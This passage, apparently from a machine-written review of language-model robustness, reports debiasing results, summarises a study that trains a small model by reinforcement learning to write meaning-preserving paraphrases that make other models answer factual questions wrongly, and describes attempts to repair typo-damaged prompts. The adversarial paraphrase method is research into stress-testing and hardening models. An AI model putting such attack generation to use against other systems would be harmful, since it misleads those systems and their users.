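|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

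These figures are averages, and the share recovered varied widely between tasks. For Llama with format changes, its standard deviation was 96.6 percentage points, so debiasing must have made some tasks worse.

The correction helps overall only if enough prompts are altered. For Llama with text changes, it regains roughly 14 per cent on altered prompts and loses 16 per cent on clean ones, so more than about half of all prompts must be altered for a net gain. For Qwen with format changes, the threshold is nearer 15 per cent of prompts.

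Debiasing also increased the share of examples with a certificate, from 9 to 56 per cent for Qwen with format changes. These certificates guarantee only that at most one in ten random variants will fail, so a search could still find one that fails. In early tests on longer answers, text changes lowered Qwen's score on school mathematics by 34 points. Correcting the model's eighth layer recovered 69 per cent of that loss, but correcting the thirty-second increased the loss.

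### Training on difficult paraphrases

Edit certificates and debiasing don't address rewording. In *Hallucination-R1* (September 2026), Yu, Wu and colleagues trained a small model to write paraphrases that make other models answer factual questions wrongly, then used the paraphrases as training data.

The generator, based on Qwen2.5-3B, is trained by reinforcement learning in two stages. It writes a group of paraphrases for each question, and the training favours those with the highest reward. In the first stage, a paraphrase gets 1 point if the judge, DeepSeek-V3, accepts it as equivalent to the original question, and up to 1 more for differing from the rest of its group. A rejected paraphrase gets nothing. In the second stage, another model answers the paraphrase, and the generator gets 1 or 2 extra points if the answer is wrong but no reward at all if it is right. This stage used about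 7,000 questions that the answering model had got right in their original wording.

The paraphrases also misled models that had not been used in the training. GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions collection. One equivalent paraphrase made it fail on 9.9 per cent of them, and at least one of five did so on 26.0 per cent. For the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 40.1 and 86.7 per cent. The special training may not have been essential. On another set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 was only prompted to write confusing paraphrases, and at least one of its five misled Qwen2.5-7B on 84.5 per cent of questions, compared with 85.8 per cent for the trained generator. People judged 83 per cent of a sample of the generator's first paraphrases to be equivalent, slightly less than the share the judge had accepted in the full set, so some of the failures probably occurred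 because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on paraphrased questions from SimpleQuestions, paired with the correct answers. They tested it on up to eight new paraphrases of each question, and some of the questions came from a second collection, PopQA.

| Measure | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
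|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over paraphrases | 21.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 6.1% | 16.9% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Right on at least one | 38.3% | 35.4% | 24.3% | 23.0% |

The model became more consistent, but the share of questions it could answer in at least one wording fell slightly. Gains were similar when other models wrote the test paraphrases, so it had not merely learned the generator's style. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned on ordinary paraphrases or on the original questions alone, so it supports training on varied wordings in general but does not show whether choosing the difficult ones helps.

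### Repairing the prompt first

Instead of changing the model, Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues tried correcting the prompt before the model answered it. They tested spell-checking, having the model repair its own prompt, and having a stronger model repair it. None of these methods consistently restored the accuracy lost to typos.

They explain this by their finding, described earlier, that restoring either a damaged word's content or the model's attention alone often fails. Reducing attention to unusual tokens lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 31 points, probably because the model uses those tokens to work out the intended word. Replacing the damaged embeddings with those of similar intact tokens raised accuracy from 42 to 52 per cent, still below the 80 per cent scored on the original prompts.

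That explanation fits changes inside the model better than it fits spell-checking. A spell-checker that recovered the exact original text would restore both content and attention, because the model would receive the original prompt. A real spell-checker's failures must therefore come from imperfect corrections. It may choose the wrong word, miss a typo that forms another real word, or change an unusual name that was right. Jiaqian Zhu and colleagues found that software could reliably detect words split into unusual tokens but could not reliably recover the originals.
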